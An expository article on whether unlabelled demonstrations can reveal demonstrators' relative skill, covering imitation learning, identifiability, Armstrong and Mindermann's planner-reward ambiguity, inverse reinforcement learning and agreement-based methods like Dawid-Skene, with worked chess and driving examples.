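# When unlabelled demonstrations can reveal who is more skilled

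## What it means to identify skill from demonstrations alone

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The recordings are called demonstrations. Their producers, called demonstrators, are usually people driving cars, steering robot arms or playing games, but sometimes they are other programs. Standard methods treat every demonstration as the work of an expert, but large collections rarely fit that description because they pool many demonstrators of uneven ability. These collections also usually have no scores. The question is whether recordings that show only who produced what can reveal which demonstrators are more skilled.

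*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with chess. Suppose we have records of thousands of games. Some of the players are grandmasters and others are beginners. Each record names the players but omits their ratings and the result, and it ends too early to show a checkmate. A chess engine could quickly sort the players by evaluating their moves, but its evaluations would be quality labels, meaning outside information about how good a demonstration, an action or a demonstrator is. Someone without such help, who doesn't even know the rules, could still notice that some players mostly choose the same moves as others in the same position, and that some repeat their move when a position recurs while others vary. Whether either pattern tracks playing strength depends on how people go wrong, and the records don't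 include that information.

Chess moves contain traces of skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games, then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The classifier was 90.5% accurate, against 69.3% for the same procedure on a network with random weights. So the model learned to track something close to skill, though it was trained only to predict game records. But Karvonen needed known ratings to train the classifier. Without them, the experiment offers no way to tell which of the many quantities inside the network represents skill, or whether higher values of it mean stronger or weaker play.

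### States, policies and occupancy

A chess endgame with two decisions illustrates the basic terms. In position A, White can move the king or push a pawn. Pushing the pawn gives up the win and ends the example. Moving the king leads to position B, where White chooses between a winning move and a drawing one. The positions are states and the moves are actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as A, king move, B, winning move. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In both positions, the right move has a probability of 90% under Anna's policy and 60% under Ben's. Reward is a number that measures how well an action serves the goal. Here it is 1 for the winning move in B and 0 for everything else.

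Occupancy measures how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

d(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. With γ = 0.9, Anna's occupancy of the winning move in B is the discount for one step, times her chance of reaching B, times her chance of then choosing correctly, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Ben's is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, multiplies the whole expression by 1 − γ, which turns occupancy into a probability distribution for tasks that never end.

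Occupancy is useful because, as *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out, a policy's expected discounted reward equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of occupancy times reward. Anna's total is therefore 0.729 and Ben's 0.324. Skill here means how well a demonstrator's behaviour serves the intended goal, and by that measure Anna is well ahead. Unlimited recordings would reveal both players' occupancies but not the rewards, which are also needed to calculate these totals.

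### Identifiability and estimation error

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, gives the basic requirement: a quantity is identified only if different values of it imply different distributions of the observable data. For demonstrations, let s be the list of everyone's skills and u everything else that is unknown, such as the best policy and the way people err. Each combination implies a probability distribution P(s, u) over recordings. Skill is identifiable if P(s, u) = P(s′, u′) can hold only when s = s′. If two different lists of skills give the same distribution, no method can distinguish them, however many recordings are available.

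Estimation error is a separate problem from identification, and more data reduces it. After 25 visits to position A, the observed share of Ben's king moves has a standard error of about 10 percentage points; after 2,500 visits, it is about one point. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with separating the two problems in 1949. Lewbel's survey describes an identification problem from 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. More price records of the same kind would have estimated the supply curve more precisely without revealing the demand curve.

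Identification can also succeed in part. Basse and Bojinov's framework covers functions of the unknown quantities, which the data may determine even when they don't determine the quantities themselves. For example, someone who knows only that a number's square is 4 knows its size but not its sign. Assuming that the number is not negative settles the sign. Similarly, recordings might determine the ratio of Anna's skill to Ben's, or which of them is better, without determining either person's level, and an added assumption might then determine both levels. Lewbel notes more generally that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

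### From an exact level to nothing

The possible answers run from strong to weak, and they suit different purposes.

| What unlimited data would fix | Enough for | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact level | Deciding whether anyone is good enough to copy | Nothing about skill |
| Level up to a common scale | Weighting each demonstrator's data | Whether the whole group is strong or weak |
| Order | Picking the best demonstrator or dropping the worst | How much more the best should count |
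| Order up to reversal | Finding the two ends of the group | Which end is the good one |
| Nothing | No choice among demonstrators | Everything |

Position A alone can produce most of these cases. Beliaev and colleagues place expertise on a scale from 0, a player who picks uniformly at random, to 1, a player who follows the best policy. A player at 0.8 follows the best policy with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks at random. If the best policy always moves the king, Anna's 90% puts her at 0.8 and Ben's 60% puts him at 0.2.

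An observer who does not know the rules cannot rule out that the best policy makes the king move only 95% of the time. If it does, Anna's level is 0.89 and Ben's is 0.22, and the recordings look exactly the same. Beliaev and colleagues point out that, in general, the true best policy can look like a low-expertise version of some other policy. The levels change, but Anna still has four times Ben's expertise, so skill is identifiable up to a common scale.

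Relative reliability is enough for weighting demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate a shared reward from everyone's behaviour and weight each demonstrator in proportion to an estimated reliability. Doubling every weight leaves each person's relative contribution unchanged.

The ratio depends on what poor play looks like. Suppose the best policy always moves the king, and weak players follow a bad habit instead of choosing at random. If that habit is always to push the pawn, the mixture weights become 0.9 for Anna and 0.6 for Ben, and the ratio falls from 4:1 to 3:2. The observer can still rank Anna higher if they know that good play favours the king move more than poor play does. Without that knowledge, the pawn push might be the good move and the king move the bad habit, in which case the same recordings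 would give weights of 0.1 for Anna and 0.4 for Ben.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a method that estimates skill without labels. An estimated level α may really stand for 1 − α, so an expert checks a few of the method's judgments to determine which it is. An order that might be reversed gives no information about which of two players is better, but among twenty players it narrows the search for the best to two candidates and places everyone else in order between them. If nothing constrains the goal or the errors, it is a theorem that behaviour alone cannot determine even a reversible ranking.

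### Decisiveness, conformity and training value

Some properties of behaviour, such as decisiveness, are easier to observe than skill, and people readily mistake them for it. Beliaev and Pedarsani separate decisiveness from skill with a model in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β(r + ε)). Here r is the true reward, ε (the reward bias) is the difference between the reward a demonstrator acts on and the true one, and β (precision) is how reliably the demonstrator picks what looks best to them.

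Under this model, if the king move in position A has a reward of 1 and the pawn push has a reward of 0, Anna's 90% corresponds to a precision of about 2.2 with no bias, and Ben's 60% to about 0.4. The ratio is 5.4, whereas the earlier model gave 4, so a ratio of skills depends on the model of error. A third player, Clara, has a precision of 3 but overrates the pawn push by 2 points. She is the most decisive of the three but also the worst, because she makes the king move only about 5% of the time.

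In human chess, the two properties tend to go together. *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a model that predicts people's moves at different ratings, reports that worse moves are harder to predict. Its explanation is that good moves are more certain and poor ones can be more random. The finding is about moves, though, and a player with a firm misconception, like Clara, would be an exception.

Conformity is just as unreliable. If a whole club has learned the same faulty opening, the one member who plays it correctly looks like the odd one out. Players also differ in taste. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that its developers fine-tuned separately on the games of 14 players, ten current top players and four historical ones. For 13 of the 14, the tuned copy matched the player's moves in unseen games more often than the original model did, by up to 3.2 percentage points. Every copy's playing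 strength stayed within 40 Elo points of the original, so the personal habits the copies had picked up made little difference to how well they played.

Training value is how much a demonstration improves a program that learns from it. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) distinguishes this from a quality score, which measures what a demonstration shows rather than how training on it changes the policy. The clearest measurements are in *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 successful demonstrations of a robot arm fitting a square nut onto a rod, given by six operators at three skill levels. Two selection methods each picked 75 demonstrations with the same make-up: 16 from higher-skill operators, 24 from the middle group and 35 from lower-skill operators. Policies trained on the first selection succeeded 47.0% of the time, and those trained on the second succeeded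 58.0% of the time.

The 75 shortest demonstrations included 60 from higher-skill operators and only three from lower-skill ones. Training on them reached 63.0%, compared with 62.5% for a random 75 and 79.7% for all 300. Each of the small selections had only three training runs, so modest differences between them mean little. Still, after Xu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no selection in the study's main comparisons significantly beat the full data, although the confidence intervals do not rule out useful gains.

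Weak demonstrators can be useful because their mistakes may cancel out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and it played at a level of about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. They explain this as a majority vote, in which weak players err in different ways, so the good move is often the most common choice. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the data.

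How a demonstration affects the policy also depends on the task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on the nut task, while about 15% of the data was enough on an easier lifting task. It suggests that lower-quality demonstrations may even help on forgiving tasks. Similarly, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that when one language model learns from another, a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student, and strengthening the teacher further can leave the student worse off.

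Training a better policy is weak evidence that a method has identified who is skilled. The direct test is to compare the method's skill estimates with ratings or known skill levels. Success on individual attempts is an imperfect substitute for these, because skilled operators sometimes fail and clumsy ones sometimes succeed. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, treats skill and success as separate targets and finds that a score can rank operators well but still fail to pick out successful attempts.

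### The assumptions that could make skill visible

Inferring skill from unlabelled behaviour requires assumptions about the demonstrators. Shared goals means that all demonstrators are trying to achieve the same thing, so differences in their behaviour come from ability rather than aim. Independent errors means that, once the right action is known, one demonstrator's mistake gives no information about another's. Overlap means that demonstrators have acted in some of the same states, so their choices there can be compared. Agreement among experts means that skilled demonstrators tend to choose alike, while unskilled ones go wrong in different ways.

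## Why behaviour alone does not fix a ranking

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's complete behaviour is compatible with every possible goal if nothing limits how badly the person may pursue it. The paper is about how a machine might learn what people want, but the result applies equally to skill, because nobody can judge how well a person pursues a goal without knowing the goal.

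### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

The proof divides behaviour into a reward and a planner. The reward R gives every state-action pair a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps a reward to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A grandmaster and a beginner can share the goal of winning but have different planners, so the grandmaster plays strong moves and the beginner blunders. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows both the policy and the environment perfectly, to set estimation error aside.

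Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Observing π therefore rules out no reward.

An agent that does not know the reward can do very badly. Regret is the amount by which a policy's total reward falls short of the best achievable total. For any policy the agent adopts, some reward gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward. That largest regret equals the widest gap between the best and worst achievable totals under a single reward. The policy's regret under the reward with this gap and its regret under the negated reward add up to the gap, so one of them is at least half of it. In a single choice between a move worth 1 and a move worth −1, the gap is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other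 rule guarantees less. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. The referee thought the paper's main novelty was its treatment of simplicity.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and the usual remedy for contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this remedy fails, using three degenerate pairs that fit any policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that Anna from the chess example always plays the same move in a given position. The pairs then describe her as follows:

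- An indifferent planner with zero reward. Anna wants nothing and plays her moves by rote.
- A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever move Anna makes and 0 for every other move. She wants only to play exactly as she does, and she is flawless at it.
- An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. Anna dislikes precisely the moves she makes, and she always picks the one she likes least.

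If we apply each description to everyone, the first makes all demonstrators equally good because nothing matters, the second makes them all perfect, and the third makes them all as bad as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible pair into the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair's, and a preference for simplicity cannot exclude it.

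A fourth pair, −p and −R, is the most serious problem for a ranking. The negated planner −p does with any reward what p does with the opposite reward, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If Anna wants to win and plays well, the negated pair describes her as someone who wants to lose and is very bad at it. It differs from the true explanation only by two minus signs, but it makes her a weak player instead of a strong one. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan asked the AI researcher Rohin Shah whether anyone could tell a perfect optimiser from someone who does exactly the worst thing for the opposite reward. Shah agreed that this is a problem without additional assumptions.

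The simplicity result depends on the programming language, because program length does. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol code and every other pair has an enormously long one, so the true pair would be the simplest. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which building the degenerate and negated pairs adds at most c to the length of the program. Ordinary programming languages need only a few lines to do this, so the restriction seems mild, although what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The NeurIPS referee who reviewed an earlier draft also objected that the constant might be large. If it is, being "among the simplest" means little, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially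 with their length.

Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that a sensible explanation has to quantify every bias in every situation, and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures and within one person over time, and nobody has found a simple recipe for making them.

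These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but that does not quite establish the conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. Similarly, one could always replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that happens, yet few would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The reversal, however, does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be at most c longer, and a difference of a few symbols of code is weak evidence that someone wants to win.

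Counting computing time as well as program length does not remove the problem, because the indifferent planner does not use its reward and so runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### From one person to several demonstrators

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single person. The extension to several demonstrators that follows is derived here and is not one of their results.

Suppose demonstrators 1 to n have policies π₁ to πₙ and share one reward r, but each has their own planner. By the first theorem, for any r and each demonstrator i, there is a planner that turns r into πᵢ. All the recordings together therefore place no restriction on the shared reward.

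Demonstrator j's expected total is reward times occupancy, r · dⱼ, so j ranks above k exactly when

r · (dⱼ − dₖ) > 0.

The recordings fix the n occupancies, which form the rows of a matrix D, so the list of everyone's totals is Dr. If the occupancies are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then Dr = v has a solution r for every list of totals v. The totals can therefore be put in any order, and scaling r down to fit between −1 and 1 does not change that order. All n! possible orders are thus compatible with the recordings.

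Linear independence is a weak condition, which as many as 301 demonstrators can satisfy in a task with 100 states and four actions in each. When it fails, some rankings are impossible under any reward. For example, someone who behaves like one colleague on half of their runs and like another on the rest has an occupancy halfway between theirs, and no reward can rank that person above both.

Suppose two drivers follow a fixed route that is 80% clear road and 20% pedestrian crossings, however they drive. The occupancies below are scaled to sum to 1.

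| | Fast on clear road | Slow on clear road | Fast at crossings | Slow at crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Careful driver | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

If driving fast earns 1 and driving slowly earns 0, the fast driver's total is 0.88 and the careful driver's is 0.26. On this account, the careful driver wants to arrive early but overestimates the danger. If driving slowly earns 1 and driving fast earns 0, the fast driver's total is 0.12 and the careful driver's is 0.74. On this account, the fast driver wants to be safe but underestimates the danger. Both accounts fit both sets of recordings exactly.

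The ranking can be undetermined even when everyone agrees on what is good and bad. Suppose driving fast scores 1 point on a clear road and loses w points at a crossing. The fast driver totals 0.72 − 0.16w and the careful driver totals 0.24 − 0.02w. The fast driver is better if w is below about 3.4, and the careful driver is better if it is above.

A third, adaptive driver drives fast on clear roads as often as the fast driver and at crossings as rarely as the careful driver. The three occupancies are linearly independent, so every ranking of the drivers should be possible. The first two columns below show the reward for driving fast in each setting, with the reward for driving slowly fixed at 0.

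| Clear road | Crossings | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fast, adaptive, careful |
| 1 | −1 | Adaptive, fast, careful |
| 0.2 | −1 | Adaptive, careful, fast |
| −1 | −1 | Careful, adaptive, fast |
| −1 | 1 | Careful, fast, adaptive |
| −0.2 | 1 | Fast, careful, adaptive |

All six orders appear, so the recordings do not determine the ranking, even up to reversal. The last two rows reward speeding only where people cross the road. This looks absurd because of what we already know about driving, not because of anything in the recordings.

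### Why more recordings and new environments do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has other ambiguities that are more familiar and less serious. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Neither does potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to such shaping, even if the observer knows the formula that turns rewards into choices.

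Potential-based shaping does not change the ranking of demonstrators who start from the same state. Over a whole run, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so every demonstrator's total reward shifts by the same amount.

One way to reduce this ambiguity, used in economics, is to fix the reward of one action in each state in advance, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are free choice probabilities in the data. Combining observations from several environments also narrows the set of possible rewards, a result that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits to Cao and colleagues (2021).

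The ambiguity between planner and reward is worse because it changes the ranking and new environments do not reduce it. A planner specifies what the person would do in every environment. In each one, the negated planner with the negated reward produces the same behaviour as the original pair, so no experiment can distinguish them. Negating the shared reward and every demonstrator's planner leaves all the predictions unchanged but reverses the whole ranking. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that builds on the paper, similarly argues that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability.

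Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that requiring people to plan in the same way across similar tasks is not enough. Someone who maximises the true reward in every task still behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative in every task.

### Assumptions that restore part of an answer

A program can still copy or predict behaviour, because the rival explanations all predict the same behaviour. It runs into difficulty when it has to judge the people it learns from or do better than them. For this reason, Paul Christiano urged researchers in an earlier forum post to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes.

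A weak assumption about planners can make a large difference. Shah and colleagues tested one in simulated grid worlds with 12 kinds of demonstrator, including optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, some with added noise. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 demonstrations. When they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, an agent following the inferred rewards earned 86.4% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 2.6% without that initial training.

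In new grids, the version without the starting point nevertheless predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves more accurately (72.4%) than the version with it (63.6%). As expected from the theorem, accurate prediction was therefore not evidence that the inferred rewards were right.

Shah and colleagues also tried a second assumption, that the observer knows the true rewards for some tasks. With known rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, the average was 89.5%, compared with 67.0% when assuming everyone was optimal and 79.7% when assuming everyone was noisily rational. Learning the demonstrators' biases therefore helped, but the learned planner was imprecise. For an optimal demonstrator, it reached about 86%, whereas an exact planner reached 98.1%. The demonstrators were all simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the starting point would suit real people.

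*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on known rewards. It trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The method needs no theory of how people err, and the demonstrations may be arbitrarily poor. But new demonstrators must behave in the same ways as those in the training data, and someone has to supply the rewards for that data.

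*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a particular form of learning, in which a person's average regret per step shrinks to zero over time. An observer can do nearly as well as this person by copying their most recent action in each state. The observer learns the best actions, but the researchers prove that no method can guarantee recovery of the full reward. If the person instead chooses by the exponential formula introduced earlier, with a known precision and increasingly accurate estimates of the reward, the observer can also recover the reward.

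Knowing only the best action in each state is not always enough to rank imperfect demonstrators. In the driving example, we might know that drivers should go fast on clear roads and slow down at crossings. That would put the adaptive driver first, but the fast and careful drivers could still come in either order.

When several people share a reward, assuming a particular form for their errors can narrow the possible rankings to one and its reverse. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove such a result for experts who compare pairs of recorded runs. In their model, the probability that an expert prefers one run depends on the difference in reward multiplied by that expert's trust value, which is negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse run. If the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the reward up to a constant and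 a sign, and the trust values up to the same sign. Hosseini and colleagues settle the sign by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests where this was true, their method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, treat skill as an input. Someone declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best achievable total, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal if the limits are tight and the behaviour is varied enough. In the driving example, declaring that the fast driver falls at most 0.15 short would leave only the first of the six rewards in the table. Kim and colleagues must first fix the overall scale of the reward, because otherwise a small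 enough reward would satisfy any limit. The declared limits are quality labels, so the method does not infer skill from behaviour alone.

Irrational behaviour can still be informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases and found that, for most biases, some degree of the bias revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, as long as the observer modelled it correctly. In their example, a rational driver merges the same way whatever speed they prefer, but a short-sighted driver reveals their preference by behaving differently depending on it, sometimes starting to pass on the right. But when the observer wrongly treated biased demonstrators as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

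This sensitivity to error is the main weakness of assuming a planner. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2022 result that the exponential formula reliably leads to the best policies only if people take the best action most often. They also cite work showing that in tasks with continuous actions, tiny errors in the model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error.

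Assuming that an expert is right has a similar limitation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an expert who acts on a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. A reward learned this way includes the expert's mistakes, so a method cannot use it to expose them.

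Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hold that people cannot have derived them from observation alone.

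They also suggest looking inside the decision-maker. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win the money and believe from the cards that her hand is stronger. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he will. She makes the same call in both cases, but the program that produces it estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. Reading the program would show which case is true only if the observer knew what its variables stood for, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

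### What a shared goal adds

The derivation for several demonstrators used the same reward for everyone. Assuming a shared goal therefore does not rule out any ranking if the goal is unknown and people can err in any way. Given the theorem, ruling out rankings requires either learning something about the goal or limiting the errors people can make.

If the reward is known, the ranking can be calculated without a theory of how people plan. Partial knowledge of the reward can also be enough, because demonstrator j ranks above demonstrator k if r · (dⱼ − dₖ) is positive for every reward r that remains possible. Someone who knows only that speed is good on clear roads and bad at crossings can place the adaptive driver first. To order the other two, they would also need to know whether speeding at a crossing loses more than about 3.4 times the reward that speed gains on a clear road. But this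 kind of information labels the quality of actions, so it goes beyond unlabelled demonstrations.

Unlabelled demonstrations can reveal who chooses better if we assume that everyone shares a goal and chooses the better of two actions more often than not. In position A of the chess example, Anna and Ben both usually make the king move, so it must be the better move. Anna makes it more often, so she chooses better than Ben there. These two assumptions can't both hold for the drivers. On clear roads, the fast driver goes fast 90% of the time and the careful driver goes slowly 70% of the time, and no single reward makes both of these the better choice. Either the drivers want different things or one of them usually chooses the worse action, and the recordings don't show which.

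## Ranking demonstrators by their agreement in shared situations

Ranking Anna above Ben in position A depended on assuming that both usually find the better move there. With records from many positions, the observer can assume less. If several demonstrators have acted in the same states and make independent errors, the observer can infer how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement among them. This requires an assumption only about the ability of the group as a whole.

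### Questions without an answer key

The idea comes from medicine and anthropology. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patient records. Their model estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response, which it treats as a hidden variable. It assumes that the observers make independent errors.

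Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation-maximisation (EM), which they call a "slow but sure" method. EM starts with a guess at the true responses, such as the majority's answers, and uses it to estimate how often each observer is right. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants know most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder founded what is now called cultural consensus theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) to deal with this problem. In one of their examples, tennis players agree with each other about the game more than non-players do, because the players know the same facts. The theory assumes that the same right answers apply to everyone, that people answer independently given those answers, and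 that each person's competence is the same on every question.

Each state that several demonstrators have reached can be treated as a test question, and the action each person takes there as their answer. The missing answer key would list the right action for each state. In the simplest case, every state has two possible actions.

### How three demonstrators reveal their accuracy

Let G be the right action in a state, coded as +1 or −1, and let Xᵢ be the action that demonstrator i takes. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) describes each person by a reliability θ = 2 × accuracy − 1. θ is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. With two actions, θ matches the expertise scale on which Anna scored 0.8 and Ben 0.2.

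The model assumes that +1 and −1 are right equally often and that a person is equally accurate in both cases. In chess, where the available moves differ from position to position, the observer can create this balance by tossing a coin to decide which move to code as +1.

Let qᵢⱼ be the share of shared states in which i and j agree minus the share in which they disagree. Matching choices multiply to +1 and differing choices to −1, so qᵢⱼ is the average of XᵢXⱼ. Given G, the average of Xᵢ is θᵢG. Independent errors allow us to multiply the two averages, and G² is always 1, so

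qᵢⱼ = θᵢG × θⱼG = θᵢθⱼ.

A third player, David, is right 80% of the time. He and Anna are both right in 72% of positions and both wrong in 2%, so they agree in 74% and disagree in 26%.

| Pair | Agree | Disagree | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and David | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Anna and Ben | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |
| David and Ben | 56% | 44% | 0.12 |

An observer who has only the last column can work backwards. Number the players 1 (Anna), 2 (David) and 3 (Ben). Multiplying Anna's two agreements and dividing by the agreement between the other two cancels their reliabilities:

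θ₁² = q₁₂q₁₃ / q₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

Anna's reliability is therefore 0.8, if we take the positive root. David's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and Ben's is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. These reliabilities correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, which the observer has recovered without knowing the right move in any position.

Two demonstrators would not be enough. Anna and David's 0.48 could be 0.8 × 0.6, 0.6 × 0.8 (which reverses their order), or 0.5 × 0.96. All of these predict the same records, so more games would not distinguish them. Each reliability must be at least 0.48 in size, because neither can exceed 1 in size, so either both players are right at least 74% of the time or both are wrong at least 74% of the time. Adding a third player who guesses would not help, because the formula for Anna would then divide zero by zero.

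A weak third player helps, but only with a lot of data. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating Anna's accuracy from these three players takes about 26 times as many shared positions as it would with an answer key, because David and Ben agree only slightly more often than they disagree and the formula divides by that small difference. If all three players were as accurate as Anna, about 1.4 times as many positions would be enough. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this kind of increase in the data needed. In hard cases, halving the reliability of the best available comparison partners multiplies the number of questions needed by roughly 16.

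Romney and colleagues tested the approach by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions and estimating each student's competence only from the agreement between students' answers. With two options, their measure of competence equals θ. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with those from the answer key, and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.49 from the key.

They then repeated the analysis with only four students, two strong and two weak. The table below compares their results with those of the three-person formula, applied to their agreement figures. For each student, the formula uses the two others who agree most with each other.

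| Student | Three-person formula | Fit to all six pairs | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Both methods separate the strong students from the weak ones, but they also put student 5 well ahead of student 9, who had the same score. Forty questions are too few to distinguish students this finely. Student 5's estimate is 0.99 when students 2 and 9 are used for comparison, but it would have been 0.42 with students 2 and 29, or 0.48 with students 9 and 29.

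### Better than chance on average

The equation θ₁² = 0.64 also has a negative solution. The three reliabilities could be −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, with the right and wrong moves exchanged in every position. Anna would then be right 10% of the time, David 20% and Ben 40%. Every product θᵢθⱼ stays the same, and so does the probability of every combination of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversal in a single person's behaviour, but here the assumptions about errors leave no other ambiguity.

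Bonald and Combes prove that the reliabilities are identifiable if at least three people have nonzero reliability and the average reliability is positive. Individuals may still be worse than chance. If Ben's reliability were −0.2, his agreements with Anna and David would be −0.16 and −0.12. The formula would still give Anna 0.8, and the negative agreements would show that Ben is wrong more often than right.

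An observer can also choose the sign by assuming that most people are better than chance, as *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) suggests. This can conflict with the assumption that average reliability is positive. Suppose three demonstrators have reliabilities of −0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Most are better than chance, but the average is −0.1, so an observer who assumes a positive average would reverse all the signs and rank the worst demonstrator first.

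Either assumption seems mild for people trying to do a task well, but it can fail where intuition misleads them. Romney and colleagues used the students' competence estimates to infer the answer key, and got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of the students accepted. One such question does little harm, but if most of the shared states were like it, the method would rank the better demonstrators last, because they would make the common mistake less often than the rest.

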